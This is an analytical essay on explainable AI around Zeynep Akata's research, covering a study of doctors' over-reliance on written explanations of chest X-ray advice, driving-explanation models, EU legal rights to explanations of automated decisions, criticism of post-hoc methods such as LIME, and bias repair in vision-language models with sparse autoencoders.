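The doctor now accepts 84 recommendations instead of 70, and a survey would probably find that she trusted the system more. But while she accepts 8 more right recommendations, she also accepts 12 wrong ones instead of 6. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than one and a third times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the explanations have made things worse. The result also depends on the system's accuracy. With the same changes in acceptance rates, she would on average accept 9.5 more right recommendations and 1.5 more wrong ones if the system were right in 95 of 100 cases, but 5 more right and 15 more wrong if it were right in 50.

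In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of effect among 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The lead author, Maxime Kayser, had earlier worked on written explanations in a project that CORDIS lists among DEXIM's results. Each participant examined 80 X-rays, and for each one the AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. Its suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time.

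Every participant saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map of the regions that had influenced it, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. They believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The program that wrote the explanations worked much like Akata's 2016 bird system, using both the image and the classifier's answer. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, but the study did not measure faithfulness.

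Averaged over all the cases, the four conditions produced no significant difference in accuracy. The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong:

- When the AI was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both kinds, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a heat map.
- When the AI was wrong but its explanation contained mostly correct information, participants with a written explanation were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with it than participants with no explanation.
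- When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations gave the best results, because participants tended to agree anyway.

Written explanations made people more likely to agree with the model but no better at judging when it was right, as in the invented example, though the real effects were smaller. Participants still ranked written explanations first and heat maps last, below no explanation at all. On average, they thought the model with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text. Choosing between these explanations by user preference would have meant picking the kind that led to the most over-reliance.

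One result supports Akata's approach. When good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, participants given both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those given no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than those given text alone. Akata has long wanted systems to give reasons in words and point to the evidence, and here adding the heat map seems to have made the text safer. But a doctor can't know in advance whether the quality of an explanation matches the quality of the advice. When it did not match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and the combination may have lowered it too.

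The study took place online, with no real patients, and the written explanations came from a small model trained on radiology reports. A current conversational model would write better explanations and might answer follow-up questions. That could help doctors find mistakes, but it could also make wrong advice more convincing, and in this study good explanations of wrong advice did the most damage.

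### Explaining a car's actions

The DEXIM case of the self-driving car builds on earlier research in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), on which Akata was senior author. The paper says a car's explanations should help people accept the car, anticipate what it will do, and communicate with it. It separates introspective explanations from after-the-fact rationalizations, and concedes that rationalizations can help with acceptance but are less useful for the other two purposes. Passengers could therefore accept a car because of explanations that had little to do with its driving.

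The team tried to tie the reasons to the driving. A controller received video from a camera behind the windscreen and predicted the car's acceleration and change of course. It also produced an attention map, which gave each region of the picture a weight. A second program wrote what the car was doing and why, for example that it was slowing down because the light was red. In the most successful version, this program had its own attention map, and training penalised it for looking at different places from the controller:

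penalty = Σᵢ cᵢ log(cᵢ / eᵢ)

Here cᵢ and eᵢ are the controller's and the explaining program's weights for region i. The penalty is zero when the two maps are identical. Another version used the controller's map directly, and a third had no penalty, so it produced rationalizations.

For training, the team collected 6,984 videos with about 77 hours of human driving. Annotators imagined that they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver did and why. The car's explanations were therefore modeled on onlookers' guesses about the drivers' reasons. The paper calls these guesses rationalizations.

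Judges then rated explanations for 250 video clips. They found 66.0 per cent correct for the version with the penalty, 64.0 per cent for the rationalizations, a difference of about five clips, and 62.4 per cent for the version that used the controller's map directly. In one example, the best version's explanation mentioned a slow car ahead that the rationalization missed. But the judges assessed whether a reason fitted the video, not whether it had influenced the controller, and the team acknowledged that the controller may attend to regions that have no effect on its actions. The paper shows that a program can write plausible explanations, but it did not test the hope that they make people accept self-driving cars, since nobody rode in a car or reported how much they trusted one.

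Later researchers turned to commentary driving, in which drivers say aloud what they notice and what they are about to do. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) cites both the 2018 paper and work from 2022 by Kunze and others on producing such commentary from spoken thoughts. A driver's own words should be better evidence of that driver's reasons than an onlooker's guess, but they still cannot show why a car's controller braked.

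### Explanations as scientific hypotheses

Akata's Krupp slides repeat the eye and cornea examples under the title "The Important Role of Explainability for Science". Both examples are conversations about a diagnosis, but scientists can also use explanations as hypotheses. In the interview for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Samek mentions that explainable models helped researchers discover a new structural class of antibiotics. Researchers doing such work do not need to trust the explanation, because they can make the substance and test whether it kills bacteria.

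Akata told Authaler that researchers need to find out what makes a model succeed in some cases and fail in others, a remark that fits the use of AI in science better than the argument about trust does. A wrong explanation may waste some of a laboratory's time, but the next experiment can expose it. A patient who reads that her enlarged veins may indicate diabetes cannot test the explanation herself and depends on a doctor to order a blood test.

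## Explanation, accountability and the correction of models

A patient who cannot test an explanation may still want someone to be accountable if the diagnosis is wrong. Two institutions connected with Akata suggest that explanations help with this. The Alfried Krupp Foundation claims that they help users detect errors and decide responsibly. In Akata's profile, the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning promises more transparent AI systems, "such that they are more accountable and in accordance with the GDPR", the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The profile is unsigned but uses "we", so the wording may well be Akata's.

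Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision and that others can make them correct it. An explanation doesn't supply that person or correct the decision. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan and its explanation correctly gives the applicant's low recorded income as the reason, but the bank has recorded the wrong income. The explanation exposes the error, but the applicant still needs someone at the bank who has to deal with her complaint, and a regulator or court that can force the bank to reconsider if it ignores her. The system's user is the bank, not the applicant, and the bank may have little interest in looking for errors that don't harm it.

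Accountability can exist without explanation too. A law could make banks compensate everyone they wrongly refuse, even when the banks cannot say what went wrong. But reasons make it much easier to object to a decision. In *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), the philosopher Stefan Buijsman points out that someone may accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning. Knowing which data the system used and how accurate it is would not help that person. Reasons also help an organisation find out why a mistake happened and who should fix it. Without them, an employee who followed the system can blame it, and nobody can say what was wrong with it.

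*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) treats responsibility and explanation as separate problems. It is about combining human and machine intelligence so that machines extend people's abilities instead of replacing them. The paper calls for systems that are collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. For responsible systems, it recommends that designers build in ethical and legal concerns from the start. Akata is the first of more than 20 authors, but the list is alphabetical, so her position does not show how much she wrote.

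### What European law requires

The CORDIS description of Akata's DEXIM project includes a stronger legal claim, that under the GDPR "an automatic decision maker is required to be transparent by law". This is partly right. The GDPR protects personal data, so it does not apply to a system that identifies birds or predicts hurricanes, the latter being one of the project's own examples. Its special rules on automated decisions mainly concern those that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The organisation responsible for the data, not the machine, must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", which does not necessarily require a model that people can follow.

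When the project began in 2019, lawyers disagreed about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) lists the main positions. Goodman and Flaxman thought it did, and Selbst and Powles reached the same conclusion from a plain reading of the text. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it did not, and that the law required only general information about how a system works, not the reasons for a particular decision after it was made. The regulation does mention an explanation of the decision reached, but only in a recital, a part of the introduction that is not binding in itself.

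The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, largely settled the matter in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least adequately explain why it could not. The court that had to enforce this decision did not know what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

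The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how, and to challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable method. If a company says the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

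The ruling makes the DEXIM claim look better than it did in 2019, at least for decisions about people. But the words "actually applied" set a standard that many explanations in Akata's research would not meet. The 2016 bird system wrote a plausible reason without access to the classifier's workings. A credit company that did the same would be describing reasons someone might have had for refusing the customer. The 2018 system's "why not" answers resemble the method the court suggests, but the team did not check whether changing the bird's bill would have changed the classification. A credit company would have to run a similar check, for example by entering a higher income and seeing whether the system accepted the customer.

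The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under Article 86, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand that the deployer, the organisation using an AI system, give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must have based the decision on a listed high-risk system. The list includes many uses in employment, education and access to essential services. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the article clearly covers final decisions that an employee makes with a system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

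Article 86 of the AI Act follows the Act's general date of application, which was 2 August 2026 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The amending regulation that EUR-Lex published in July 2026 left the article unchanged but postponed other rules for the listed systems until 2 December 2027. These include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The right is therefore formally in force, but a company might argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet.

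Even after 2027, Article 86 will probably not cover medical devices and cars, two of the DEXIM project's main examples. They usually come under the Act's separate list of regulated products, to which the article does not apply. The Act places the article under the heading "Remedies", but it entitles people only to an explanation, so anyone who wants the decision changed has to rely on other law.

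### Reasons given after the decision

A right to an explanation is worth little if the explanation is wrong about the decision. Babic and Cohen think this is a common problem, and call the usual methods "insincere-by-design". They distinguish interpretable models, which are simple enough for an ordinary person to see how each input affects the result, from explainable ones, where a second and simpler model imitates a black box. Their main example is LIME, a widely used method that explains one decision at a time. For a case x, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

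L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black-box model, and L measures how much g's answers differ from f's. The weighting πₓ makes cases similar to x count for more, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. A small total means g is simple and agrees closely with the black box on cases like x.

Babic and Cohen object first that such explanations are not unique. The mathematics does not determine how to measure similarity, disagreement or complexity, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same decision. They imagine a law school that uses an algorithm to select students by undergraduate grades and admission test scores. If one explanation attributed a rejection mostly to the grades and another mostly to the test score, the applicant would not know whether to retake the test.

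The second objection is that the simple model cannot match the black box everywhere. If it could, the school could use it instead. Where the two differ, the explanation may give reasons that played no part in the decision. This matters for accountability because people usually need to know someone's real reasons before they can fairly blame or praise them, and Babic and Cohen argue that after-the-fact explanations often cannot provide those reasons.

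This objection applies more strongly to Akata's early systems than to LIME, which at least compares its explanation with the classifier's behaviour. Concept bottleneck models are closer to the interpretable models that Babic and Cohen prefer, but they can also mislead, as the experiments with altered birds showed. Babic and Cohen accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate. It is uncertain how often this happens, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off.

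Buijsman offers a way to keep some black boxes without relying on their explanations. What matters for accountability, on his view, is whether people can explain the final decision, and they may be able to do so even if an opaque system helped them to reach it. His examples give the system a different job from the person who decides:

- A system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results, which they understand.
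- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines all the others without the system's help and can explain any rejection.
- In a Swedish breast cancer screening study, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and a warning from either led to further tests.

The insurance case is the most convincing, since people rarely ask why they were paid. The sepsis case is weaker because the system may never suggest the test that would have revealed the illness. The doctor could then explain her diagnosis from the tests she ordered, but not why the crucial one was missing. She remains accountable only if she can still think of that test herself.

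This arrangement differs from simply asking a person to approve a system's answers. Buijsman cites an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with an AI system. Those whose system was 85 per cent accurate made less effort and did worse overall than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. An employer could name each recruiter as responsible, but some had evidently left much of the judgement to the system.

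Akata's sentence about the cardinal belongs to the kind of system that Buijsman would avoid in high-stakes decisions, one that gives the answer and leaves a person to check it. Such a sentence could still be useful if the system only pointed out a feature, such as a red beak or an enlarged vein, and let an expert name the bird or the disease. The expert would then give her own reasons, and it would matter more that the system's words were true of the picture than that they described its calculation.

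### From explaining models to repairing them

By November 2024 Akata was talking less about single decisions. In the Helmholtz Munich interview, she said that her whole research programme was on foundation models. She described AI agents as collaborators and said she wanted models that are "generalizable and personalizable". Such models change where a mistake is best corrected. A fault in a bird classifier affects people who look up birds, but a fault in a foundation model can spread to every product built on it, and the developers of those products may be unable to find its cause.

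Akata discusses faults of this kind in the 2026 film. "You can think of a foundation model like a mirror to society," she says, adding that a distorted mirror gives a distorted image. In MCML's summary of her argument, explainability should guide the development of models as well as audits. Researchers would identify and adjust the components responsible for flawed decisions.

The comparison to a mirror covers two different problems. If 80 per cent of the nurses in a country are women, an image generator that shows women in 95 of 100 pictures of nurses is a distorted mirror, while one that shows women in 80 accurately mirrors an unequal profession. A developer who wants 50 wants the pictures to differ from the profession as it is. An explanation can show why the generator produces 95, but not which number is right. Someone has to choose the number and, to be accountable, defend that choice.

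Research by Akata's group suggests that much of the bias does come from the models' training images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the apparent gender of people in a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They measured how often concepts appeared alongside men and women, and compared the results with the biases of CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. A simple linear calculation from these frequencies predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias. But the web differs from society, so a model can reflect its training images closely and still misrepresent the world.

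*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants* (2025), an earlier study by the group, tested 22 openly available models that answer questions about pictures. The models reproduced real imbalances between men and women in occupations. They also tended to credit women with more skills and good character traits, and to associate bad traits with men. Of the remedies the team tried, fine-tuning (training a model further on selected examples) best balanced reducing bias with preserving performance on other tasks. This supports the film's call to correct models during development, but not its account of how to do it, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without anyone knowing which component caused the problem.

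Sparse autoencoders come closer to the film's proposal. Inside a vision-language model, a picture becomes a list of numbers, x, and each number may contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder turns x into a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each entry in z then stands for one thing that a researcher can name, such as a pencil. To adjust the model, the researcher raises or lowers that entry, rebuilds x and lets the model continue from there.

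Pach and colleagues, also from Akata's group, applied the method to CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). They found that the pictures that most strongly activated a given entry resembled one another much more for the new entries than for CLIP's original ones. By changing entries, they could also influence what LLaVA, an assistant that gets its visual information from CLIP, wrote about a picture, without retraining LLaVA.

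This is better evidence about a model's reasons than a fluent sentence, because the researchers changed something inside the model and observed the effect. But it is still far from removing a bias. Lowering an entry for "woman" to stop a model from describing nurses as female by default might also make it worse at describing women who are in the picture. Buijsman warns more generally that changing the internal parts of a network changes its output, but not always as intended, because the parts interact in too many ways for anyone to foresee all the consequences. Developers would therefore have to test the adjusted model on many other tasks, including ones that seem unrelated to gender.

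Repairing a model does not undo the harm it has already caused. If Dun & Bradstreet found and corrected a faulty component in its credit system, later customers would get fairer assessments, but the customer whom the phone company had refused would still need someone to reopen the case.
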